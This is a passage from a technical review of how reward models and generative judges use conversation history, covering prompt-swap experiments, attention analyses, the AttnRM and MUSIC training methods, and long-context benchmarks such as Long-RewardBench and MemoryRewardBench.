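In this crossed design, each reply appears under several prompts and each prompt appears with several replies, so a statistical model can estimate separate effects for the reply, the prompt and the match between them. The match between a reply and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the reply. The choice of wrong prompt mattered about as much as the choice of reply.

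Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored all 18 openly released models in the study, 15 reward models and three generative judges, under these conditions, but they don't say which of them the range covers. The ratio also depends on the substitute prompts. Random prompts are mostly about unrelated topics, and with more similar prompts the match term would probably be smaller.

They tested this with closer substitutes on a smaller set of models. The table gives the average drop in a reply's score, in standard deviations of the original scores. The last column gives the average change, up or down, when a language model only reworded the prompt.

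| Reward model | Unrelated prompt | Related task | Broader question | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| URM, 8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| DPA, Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a reply scored higher with its original prompt than with any of four unrelated prompts in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. When they replaced the reply with a fixed "Thank you for your question", the original prompt gave the highest score only at the chance rate, so the result isn't explained by some prompts raising the score of every reply.

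The penalty shrinks as the new prompt becomes more similar to the old one. This is partly justified, since a good answer to one question often answers part of a broader one.

A model can learn such a penalty without training on mismatched pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. These models scored a reply 2.0 standard deviations lower when the prompt was unrelated, compared with 2.75 for models trained to predict the ratings directly.

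The penalty depends heavily on the token that marks the end of the reply. Removing that token reduced the penalty for an unrelated prompt from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-V2 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. Keep-start truncation removes the same token when it cuts into a reply, so the reward model may become much worse at detecting that the reply doesn't fit the conversation, even if most of the reply remains. OpenRLHF's practice of putting an end token back after a cut therefore looks sensible.

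### Off-topic replies and missed details

Mao and colleagues measured the difference between two replies' scores, while the crossed design measures each reply's score. The same model can produce both results. The table gives invented scores for a model that penalises off-topic replies but doesn't use turn 1.

| Context | Cookies | Almond recipe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy, then a request for macarons | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
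| Guests love almonds, then a request for macarons | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| How to change a tyre | −2.8 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

Both replies lose 3 points under the tyre question, which would produce a large match term in the crossed design. But the gap between their scores never changes, so the model always scores the almond recipe higher, even for the user with the allergy.

Real reward models are probably not this extreme. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the original HelpSteer data, which has four rated replies per prompt, to check whether the models' scores still tracked human ratings after a prompt swap. Under the original prompt, the scores from the six models in the table of penalties rose by 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations for each standard deviation by which annotators had rated a reply above the others. Under unrelated prompts, this figure fell to between 0.13 and 0.26 for three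 models and became negative for the other three, so these models' rankings of the replies did depend on the prompt.

This conflicts with the stable gaps that Mao and colleagues found, and one reason may be that they tested a model on its own training data. Of the three models that kept a positive relationship, ArmoRM and DPA had trained on HelpSteer ratings, but Tulu 3 had not, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

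Reward models may be good at penalising a reply that is plainly off-topic but less reliable at noticing a detail that separates two on-topic replies. This would explain the large penalties for unrelated prompts, the high scores in the hand-edited conversations, and the HH-RLHF model's failure to reverse most of its RPR preferences. The training data could produce this pattern if both replies in a pair are usually on-topic and only a few labels depend on a detail from earlier in the conversation. None of the five studies tested this explanation directly, and the Mistral model's 86.7% on RPR shows that some reward models can use a detail when the context states it plainly.

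Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the latest user message in the 163 multi-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set and scored the replies again. The average change in score ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models, several times the change from rewording a prompt. The earlier turns therefore affect the scores, but the experiment measured changes in the scores of single replies, which don't show whether the ranking changed. If the scores of both replies to a prompt moved together, the ranking would stay the same. That would be compatible with the small loss of accuracy when Dou and colleagues masked the early context in HH-RLHF.

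The missing test would swap one early turn while keeping the topic, the latest message and both replies fixed. In the macaron dialogue, researchers would replace the allergy in turn 1 with a fondness for almonds and measure how much the gap between the two replies' scores changes. As in a deletion test, the controls would be to change an irrelevant remark about the seating and to make the allergy swap in turn 7 instead.

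## Measurements of attention to early and late turns

Deletion and substitution treat a reward model as a black box. Other studies examine its attention, the mechanism through which a language model passes information from one token to another. They find that the last token gives each part of the context little direct attention, but early turns can still affect the score in ways these measurements don't capture.

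### Why researchers measure the last token's attention

In each layer, a token compares itself with every earlier token and gives each a match score. A function called softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and the token takes in information from the others in proportion to these weights. If $A_i$ is the match score for token $i$, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}$$

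Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

A reward model computes the score from the last token's hidden state, so anything that affects the score has to reach that token. The last token's attention weights therefore look like a record of what the model used. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies this idea in training an assistant by dividing the reward for a reply among its tokens in proportion to the last token's attention to each.

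### Special tokens get three quarters of the attention

Dou and colleagues measured these weights in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The input consists of a start marker, the context, an end marker, the reply and another end marker. They split each context into five segments of equal length and averaged the weights over groups of four layers. The table shows percentages of the last token's attention, and the last column gives the average of all seven groups.

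| Part of the input | Layers 1–4 | Layers 5–8 | Layers 25–28 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 36 | 49 | 33 | 41 |
| Context, segment 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Context, segment 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Context, segment 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Context, segment 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Context, segment 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| End marker after the context | 30 | 40 | 27 | 34 |
| Reply | 13 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

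They conclude that the model pays too little attention to the context and tends to rely on the reply. On average, the five context segments together get only 15% of the attention, but the reply gets only 10%, and in six of the seven layer groups the context gets at least as much as the reply. The comparison also depends on length. If the context is twice as long as the reply, each of its tokens gets less attention on average than a token of the reply, even though the context gets more in total. The masking experiment is better evidence of reliance on the reply than this map.

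The last segment gets about twice as much attention as the others. Since relevant text in HH-RLHF is concentrated near the end, this is roughly what a good reward model might do. The first segment gets slightly more attention than the middle ones, so attention doesn't decrease steadily towards the start.

The map also stops at layer 28, although the underlying Llama model has 32 layers. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) estimated the score after each layer of a Skywork reward model of the same size. The gap between the two replies' scores reached half its final size at about 90% of the model's depth, or around layer 29. If the HH-RLHF model works similarly, the map leaves out the layers where much of the gap appears.

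### Attention sinks and indirect paths

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the tokens that receive this extra weight, known as attention sinks. These sinks are usually first tokens, delimiters and other tokens with little meaning. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads.

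The 41% of attention on the start marker is therefore probably a tendency of the underlying language model and is weak evidence about preferences. The start marker can't contain information about the conversation in a left-to-right model, because nothing comes before it.

The end marker after the context is harder to interpret. It may also be a sink, but it comes after all seven turns of the macaron dialogue and can attend to all of them. If its hidden state summarized the conversation, the last token could get information about the allergy from the marker without attending to turn 1. Counting the marker as part of the context would raise the context's share from 15% to 49%.

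Language models do store summaries in this way. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the information at commas and other intermediate tokens to test how it affected a model's processing of sentiment. These tokens were often as important as the phrases before them, and sometimes more so. The ratio of their importance to that of the phrases rose from 0.29 to 1.15 as the intervening text grew from 0 to 22 tokens. If this pattern holds over hundreds of tokens, direct attention to early turns is an especially poor measure of their effect.

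Changing attention directly is a stronger test than measuring it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the match scores of punctuation, articles and prepositions in four small language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens got 16% to 24% more attention at short range. The models' predictions didn't clearly improve overall, and the largest model may have got worse. The rate at which a model's attention declined with distance also didn't predict how well it retrieved facts. None of the four was a reward model. The extra attention also went to function words instead of relevant facts, so a better-aimed intervention could still help.

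Nadaf found a similar mismatch in two reward models. On one pair about helpfulness, components in the last layers added most to the Skywork model's score gap, but replacing their output with that from the other reply had almost no effect, while replacing the output of the first layers had the largest effect. This causal test covered only one pair for each of three qualities, but it suggests that what arrives at the last token may not explain the score.

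The other two internal studies do not compare turns. Nadaf breaks the score down by layer and component. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks it down into recognisable concepts, but extracts them from the last token's hidden state, where information from all the turns is already mixed.

### Pairs the model judged correctly and incorrectly

If attention to the context matters, it might differ between a reward model's correct and incorrect judgments. Dou and colleagues tested this on RMB, a benchmark of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness that the model had not been trained on. This time they split the context into ten segments.

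On average across the layers, the first fifth of the context got 26% of the attention to the context when the model judged a pair correctly and 17% when it judged incorrectly. The last tenth got 16% and 20%, respectively. But the first half as a whole got almost the same share in both cases, 47% and 46%, and the difference in the first fifth disappeared from layer 21 onwards.

They also conclude that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly. The maps can't show this, because the weights of the ten segments add up to about 100% in each. A model that gave the context 5% of its total attention could produce the same map as one that gave it 50%.

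Even a real difference would not show that attention caused the correct judgments, because the two groups contain different conversations. Some pairs may be easier to judge because their conversations state the important facts first, which would also draw attention to the start.

Zang (2025) made a similar comparison on HH-RLHF in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, but divided the whole sequence, including the reply, into ten stages. Attention grew steadily in sequences the reward model judged correctly and jumped in the later stages of those it judged incorrectly. The later stages will often be part of the reply, so this is weak evidence about attention to early and late turns.

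Left-to-right attention lets each token attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, so Zang is wrong to blame it for keeping the model from interacting with earlier tokens. It does have a real limitation. The model processes the allergy in turn 1 before it reaches the request for macarons, so it can't use the request when it forms the hidden states for turn 1. Later tokens have to connect the allergy to the request.

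### AttnRM trains the model to attend to relevant segments

Dou and colleagues propose a remedy called AttnRM. Before training, a language model marks which of the context's ten segments are relevant to judging the replies. One extra term in the training objective then raises the last token's average match score for the marked text, and a second spreads the score more evenly across that text. Without the second term, the model could raise the average by giving high scores to only a few tokens.

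Let $S$ be the set of marked tokens and $\bar{A}_i$ the last token's match score for token $i$, averaged over layers. The strength $Z$ is the mean of these scores, and the disparity $J$ is their standard deviation:

$$Z = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\bar{A}_i, \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(\bar{A}_i - Z\right)^2}$$

Training minimises

$$-\Big[\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(Z_{\text{chosen}} + Z_{\text{rejected}}\right) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(J_{\text{chosen}} + J_{\text{rejected}}\right)\Big]$$

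where $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ set the weight of the two terms. Because of the minus sign in front, minimising the whole expression raises $Z$ and lowers $J$, as intended. The algorithm listing in the paper leaves out that minus sign. Taken literally, it would teach the model to prefer the worse reply and attend less to relevant text. The published formula for $J$ also mixes a sum over layers with an average. Both look like typing errors.

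A more substantial problem is that $Z$ uses match scores from before the softmax. Adding the same constant $k$ to every match score raises $Z$ but leaves the attention weights unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{A_i + k}}{\sum_j e^{A_j + k}} = \frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}$$

The model could therefore satisfy the strength term without attending more to the context. It evidently didn't rely on this alone, since the context got more attention after training. But even with more attention to turn 1, a model still has to learn from the preference labels that almond flour is dangerous for someone with a nut allergy.

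### Whether a two-point gain supports the diagnosis

The table shows pairwise accuracy, in percent, on data from sources the models had not trained on. WARM is an existing method that averages the weights of several reward models and does nothing specific to attention.

| Test data | Standard | WARM | AttnRM | AttnRM with WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.21 | 62.55 | 62.59 | 62.82 |
| SHP | 52.05 | 53.19 | 53.97 | 54.17 |
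| RMB, helpfulness | 56.24 | 57.03 | 58.08 | 58.20 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.68 | 67.41 | 68.31 | 68.42 |
| Average | 58.80 | 60.05 | 60.74 | 60.90 |

AttnRM improves on the standard model everywhere, by 1.9 points on average, but WARM alone gains 1.25. If the two methods fixed separate problems, combining them might gain about 3.2 points. Together they gain only 2.1, so some of AttnRM's benefit may come from making the model more robust in general.

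The two largest gains, on WebGPT and SHP, are also on data without earlier turns. WebGPT compares answers to a single question, and SHP compares comments on a Reddit post. These gains could therefore come from better use of the question, but not of conversation history.

Dou and colleagues then trained assistants with the different reward models and had GPT-4o compare their replies to 100 prompts per task. The assistant trained with AttnRM beat the one trained with the standard reward model by 36 wins to 20 on harmlessness, 38 to 22 on helpfulness and 62 to 29 on summarising Reddit posts, with the rest tied. The summarisation task again uses a single long input. Against the assistant trained with WARM, it won by 29 to 18, 24 to 18 and 47 to 42 on the same three tasks, but these margins could be due to chance.

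They also removed parts of the method. The next table gives each version's win rate against the standard model in percent, leaving out ties.

| Version of AttnRM | HH-RLHF prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity term only | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Strength term only | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| Both terms, entire context | 57.5 | 62.8 |
| Both terms, segments marked by Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| Both terms, segments marked by GPT-4o | 63.8 | 65.1 |

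If the model were overlooking relevant parts of the context, marking those parts should help considerably. On unfamiliar prompts, Llama's marks made no difference and GPT-4o's added about two points. Marking helped more on HH-RLHF prompts, by five or six points, but each column covers only 200 prompts with many ties, so even that gain could be chance. A control with randomly marked segments would have shown whether the method works by directing attention to the right text.

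The laptop conversation from the substitution experiments is the most direct evidence about an early turn, though it is only one case. The standard model scored the gaming laptops much higher once the final request became vaguer. AttnRM's score hardly changed, from 1.37 to 1.41, which would be expected if the model still used the user's remark about work in turn 3.

The results of Zang's remedy also leave the diagnosis in doubt. Training a reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that can attend in both directions raised average accuracy on RMB and RewardBench from 64.8% to 68.1%. But InfoRM, which targets noise in the data, reached 66.9% without changing the attention.

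Some of the same researchers have since moved from attention to the score itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, blame training pairs in which the quality of a reply depends only weakly on its context, and they report better accuracy than strong baselines. Their extra training term raises the mutual information between the context $x$ and the score $r$ for a given reply $y$:

$$I(x; r \mid y)$$

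This is zero if a reply gets the same score in every context, so the term penalises a model that ignores the context, whichever tokens it attends to. But on its own, the term would also favour a model that shifted the scores of both macaron replies by the same amount when turn 1 changed, without changing their ranking.

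## Benchmarks that test reward models on long histories

The deletion and attention experiments on HH-RLHF used short contexts, but two benchmarks test judges and reward models on uncut inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Some models still judge well at that length, while others fail completely. Many of the failures have little to do with overlooking early text.

### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which has 1,000 pairs of replies to compare and 900 sets of two to four replies to rank. Each item combines a long text with a question or instruction about it. The tasks cover document question answering, summarization, learning from examples, safety, citations, code and mathematics.

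An automatic metric, such as overlap with a reference summary, determines which reply is better. In half of the pairs, both replies come from the same model, and the researchers made one worse by adding irrelevant text to the model's input or cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from it. Truncation therefore makes some of the rejected replies bad, but the judge receives the full text. The judge may not always need the full text, because a reply based on a shortened text can look incomplete on its own. The reported results don't include a run without the text, so a correct choice doesn't prove that the judge used it.

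The first study tested four generative judges on two of the tasks. On inputs below 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was nearly perfect on questions about single documents. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The results across all pairwise tasks are more varied. The table gives percent accuracy by input length in tokens.

| Generative judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
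|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two models do better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, probably because the mix of tasks is different. Across the whole benchmark, questions about single documents make up 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000. Safety items fall from 24% to none, so comparing scores at the two lengths also means comparing different tasks.

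A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so the zeros need a different explanation. Tang and colleagues attribute scores below chance to replies in the wrong format. Con-J was built for at most 32,000 tokens, and Gemma 2 for about 8,000. A judge that found the nut allergy but gave its verdict in the wrong format would get the same zero as one that missed the allergy.

The judges' outputs showed two failure patterns. Some ignored the required format or the context, and others gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. The second pattern suggests that a judge can sometimes identify the better reply and still name the wrong one.

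### How LongRM trains judges on long inputs

Even strong models judge unreliably when the text is very long, which makes it hard to create training data for this task. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling short texts and training on long ones. They pick out the passages that matter and have a strong model judge the replies from those passages alone. They then put the discarded text back until the input reaches the target length. For the macaron dialogue, the strong model would get only turns 1 and 7, but the judge being trained would have to reach the same verdict from all seven turns.

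In the second stage, several strong models score each reply separately, and a vote determines the label. The judge then learns to prefer a judgment $J_w$, whose explanation fits the label, to $V = 2$ judgments $J_l$ whose explanations don't. The loss is a variant of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log \pi(J_w) - \frac{\beta}{V|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log \pi\big(J_l^{(j)}\big) - \gamma\right)$$

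All probabilities are conditional on the question, the long text and the replies. As in SimPO, the loss divides by the lengths $|J_w|$ and $|J_l|$, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the good judgment should outscore the bad one. The two stages together use under 4 billion tokens and take up to 36 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

The next table shows the gain in pairwise accuracy, in percent, with each task weighted by its number of pairs. The last two entries are reward models with a linear layer, trained on the same kind of data with the Bradley–Terry loss.

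| Model | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Generative judge | 40.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative judge | 40.9 | 60.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Linear layer | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Linear layer | 71.9 | 72.1 |

The generative judges gain about 19 points, but they start below chance, so some of the gain must come from learning to answer in the right format. The Skywork model can't make formatting errors. Even without the extra training, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 59.5% by the same calculation. The Skywork model's reported improvement comes almost entirely from the ranking tasks.

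Those ranking results are hard to interpret. For four replies, the paper gives chance as 4.2%, the probability of guessing the whole order correctly. But its metric scores each reply's position separately, so random guessing would average 25%.

Results on long replies also suggest that reward models with a linear layer handle long text well. On Long-form RewardBench, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became worse at detecting planted errors as replies grew longer, while the Skywork model was much less affected. They also trained models on preference pairs grouped by reply length. Reward models with a linear layer did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, but generative judges tended to do better after training on longer replies. A low length limit in training may therefore do less harm than expected. However, this experiment varied the length of the reply, not the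 length of the history, and a model could still need to train on long histories to learn to use them.

### MemoryRewardBench includes long dialogues

Long-RewardBench has no category for dialogue, and a long document differs from a long conversation, in which the user can change an earlier request or refer back to something the assistant said. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing dialogue. It measures how well language models judge the notes that another model keeps while working through a long text in pieces. The judge receives the original text, two sets of notes and the resulting answers, and has to pick the better set of notes.

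The benchmark has 2,400 pairs with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A third involve long dialogues, and the rest involve reasoning over or writing long texts. For the dialogue pairs, the researchers made the rejected notes by skipping updates after some turns. In the macaron dialogue, the rejected notes might omit the allergy because the system skipped the update after turn 1.

Dialogue was the hardest task. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 68.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 67.1%, while six of the 13 models scored below 50%. In one of the four dialogue settings, the best model reached only 45.9%. Both sets of notes in that setting led to the right answer, and the rejected set's only fault was that it missed some updates. Since conciseness is one of the criteria, a judge might have had a defensible reason to prefer the shorter notes.

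The table shows accuracy by length, in percent, for all three tasks combined.

| Generative judge | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.0 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 26.4 |

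Eight of the 12 models with results by length scored above 50% at 64,000 tokens, and the same eight did so at 128,000. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell sharply, although the model is five times the size of Qwen3-14B. The benchmark counts unreadable verdicts as wrong, which could explain part of the drop. The paper also gives two different overall averages for Llama-3.3-70B, 57.6% and 52.9%, so the model's exact scores are uncertain.

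Judges did better when each note had a short topic label, such as "personal-communication". The labels raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.9% and Qwen3-14B's from 54% to 69%. They may help a judge find the relevant part of a long record, much as the case-specific questions in MultiChallenge did.

### Order bias can look like turn-position bias

All the models in MemoryRewardBench are generative judges, so order bias can affect their verdicts. To measure it, researchers run every pair twice and swap the candidates. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy when the better candidate comes first and $p_2$ the accuracy when it comes second. Then

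$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order effect} = p_1 - p_2$$

On dialogue, Llama-3.3-70B was right 58.6% of the time when the better notes came first and 27.5% when they came second, a 31-point order effect. Its balanced accuracy was 43.1%. GLM-4.5-Air did better on dialogue when the better notes came second (63.4%, against 52.4% when they came first), but on long-context reasoning it did 30 points better when they came first. A correction for order estimated on one task could therefore reduce accuracy on another.

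Tang and colleagues also measured how often a judge kept its preference after the swap. A judge that guessed both times would do so in half of the pairs. Of seven open models, only GLM-4.5-Air exceeded that, at 63%. Most of the models were markedly inconsistent above 32,000 tokens. Judges were far more consistent when only one candidate had led to a correct answer than when both had and only the quality of the notes differed.

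Now suppose researchers want to know whether a judge neglects early turns. They compare pairs where the allergy appears in turn 1 with pairs where it appears in turn 7. The judge ignores the allergy completely and picks the first reply 70% of the time. If the safe reply comes first in 40% of the early-allergy pairs and 60% of the late-allergy pairs, the accuracies are

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 46\%, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$$

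The judge seems to handle late facts eight points better than early ones, although it uses neither. Running each pair in both orders brings both scores to 50%.

Even when response order is balanced, an order bias that grows with conversation length would pull accuracy towards 50% in long conversations. That drop could be mistaken for a failure to use early turns, so researchers need to report consistency across both orders alongside balanced accuracy.

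Condensing the history before judging can make order bias worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence in one step and decide from that evidence alone in the next. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 points lower than when the models did both in a single step, and inconsistency after swapping the order of the replies was 8 to 10 points higher. The judges may have relied more on order because they had less information to distinguish the replies.

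### Moving the decisive fact

The best-known evidence on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023), which found that question-answering models did best when the relevant information was at the start or end of the input and much worse when it was in the middle. This no longer describes simple retrieval well. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that Claude 2.1 found only 27% of facts hidden in long texts, while OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-4.1 at any position in a million tokens. *EntropyLong* (2025) reports perfect retrieval at every position up to 128,000 tokens for a model with special long-context training.

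Where the evidence appears in the input can still matter when a model has to do more than find a sentence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested five models on checking claims against supplied evidence, which is closer to judging a reply than retrieval is. The models were generally more accurate when the evidence came near the beginning or end, even though the inputs were only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

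Position affects accuracy differently in other tests. *LongCrafter* (2026) placed the relevant document at five positions among 20 documents. Models trained on earlier long-context datasets got worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 40% in one case. Models trained on LongCrafter's own data stayed nearly perfect at every position. The effect of position therefore depends on the training data as well as the task, and even its direction varies.

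Huang and colleagues moved their planted errors within the reply, not the history. No published benchmark appears to move the same decisive fact between early, middle and late turns and compare how reward models score the same two replies. Results by total length can't replace such a test, because a judge that scores 70% at 64,000 tokens could be missing facts from any part of the history.

### Judging a reply against supplied text

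ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of replies in which the right choice depends on supplied text. In some pairs, the text answers the user's question, and the better reply gives that answer. In others, the text lacks the answer, and the better reply says so. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose correctly in 92.8% of the first kind and 8.0% of the second. A model that always preferred a direct answer, regardless of the text, would score 100% and 0%.

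Preference training seems to have caused much of this. The underlying Llama model, used as a generative judge, was right in 43.2% of the unanswerable cases, even though it got credit only if it chose correctly with the replies in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, compared with 50% for a reward model that scores each reply separately.

The problem can be fixed with little data. Coman and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 pairs chosen to favor answers supported by the supplied text. About a tenth of the pairs favor admitting that the text has no answer. The models chose correctly in 66% to 83% of the unanswerable cases and still did so in about 92% of the answerable ones. Their overall accuracy was 70% to 75%, compared with 52% to 57% for versions trained without the text. A linear layer therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from using the context if the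 training labels depend on it. However, the text in these pairs is supplied specifically to answer the question, whereas a reward model for the macaron dialogue would have to detect that an old remark has become relevant.

### More turns and more tokens have different effects

Records of AI agents at work can be used to separate the number of turns from the amount of text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected 1,171 pairs of such records. Each record has between 2 and 64 turns and contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, and the agent's calls to software tools with their results. The table gives accuracy in percent. For judges that compare two candidates, the order of the candidates is balanced.

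| Turns | Generative judges | Reward models with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Accuracy peaks at 16 to 20 turns, perhaps because the shortest records mostly come from a different task. Above 30 turns, the reward models' accuracy falls almost to chance, while the generative judges' accuracy falls less. When length is measured in tokens, the generative judges decline more steeply, and several fall below chance above 32,000 tokens. The generative judges have to read both records at once, which roughly doubles their input. The longest single record has about 30,000 tokens, so the result above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs.

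Wang and colleagues also describe errors in which judges give later turns too little weight. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred an agent that had carried out the original plan. Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long record, after many harmless turns. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error occurred, and the first may also reflect a preference for completed tool calls, whichever request they served. Still, a judge that makes these errors would have the opposite problem in the macaron dialogue. If the user said in turn 5 that the guest with the allergy had cancelled, it might go on penalising the almond recipe.

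## Training on comparisons that span the whole conversation

Most preference data consist of pairs that differ only in the final turn, so anything the shared context adds to both scores cancels out. One remedy is to train reward models on pairs of whole conversations, but people rarely label these, so Li and colleagues had a language model generate them. Their method, MUSIC, changes only the training data, whereas AttnRM adds terms to the loss to steer the model's attention. MUSIC improves reward models somewhat, but a model can probably pick the better conversation in most of its pairs without using the early turns.

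### How MUSIC produces a worse conversation

Li and colleagues start from the Skywork 80K data. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, plays both the user and the assistant. The procedure works in exchanges, each made up of a user message and a reply:

1. Take a conversation from the dataset and keep a random number of its opening exchanges.
2. Make two copies. In each, the simulated user writes the next message.
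3. In the chosen copy, the simulated assistant answers that message. In the rejected copy, it first writes an altered instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and then answers the altered instruction well.
4. Add the message and the reply to each copy, discard the altered instruction, and repeat for up to five exchanges.

Suppose the simulated user asks for a macaron recipe. In the rejected copy, the assistant might change this to a question about storing macarons and answer that instead, so the transcript shows a recipe request followed by good storage tips. The user reacts separately in each copy, so the two conversations differ more with each exchange.

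Li and colleagues dropped conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, which left about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 new ones. Within that limit, a conversation of six exchanges can average at most about 340 tokens per exchange, but the average Skywork reply alone has 527, so the remaining conversations must have fewer exchanges or unusually short replies. Most of them probably also begin with a single exchange from Skywork, because it has so few multi-turn conversations.

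### What the extra pairs improve

Li and colleagues trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the original pairs and one on both sets. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

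Reasoning improves most, although MUSIC doesn't target it. Li and colleagues suggest that coherent dialogues help a model judge chains of reasoning. The gain could also have a simpler cause, since every MUSIC pair trains the model to check whether a reply answers the question.

The comparison also isn't quite even. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs in total, which is about 2.2 passes through the first model's data and 1.5 through the second's. Li and colleagues recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, so the first model may have been at a disadvantage.

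RewardBench consists mainly of single-turn pairs, so the researchers also tested best-of-N selection in conversations of three exchanges. For each user message, a Gemma assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, the reward model picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and then compared the finished conversations, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations in which the MUSIC-trained model had picked the replies, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates.

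### The last reply gives the answer away

Gemini 1.5 Pro both generated the training pairs and judged the result. As the judge, it was told to favour the assistant that follows the user's instructions better, which is the quality that MUSIC degrades in the rejected copy. The candidates in the test came from Gemma, so what the reward model learned did carry over to another model's replies. But people might not agree with Gemini's judgments, and Li and colleagues name this dependence on language models as a limitation.

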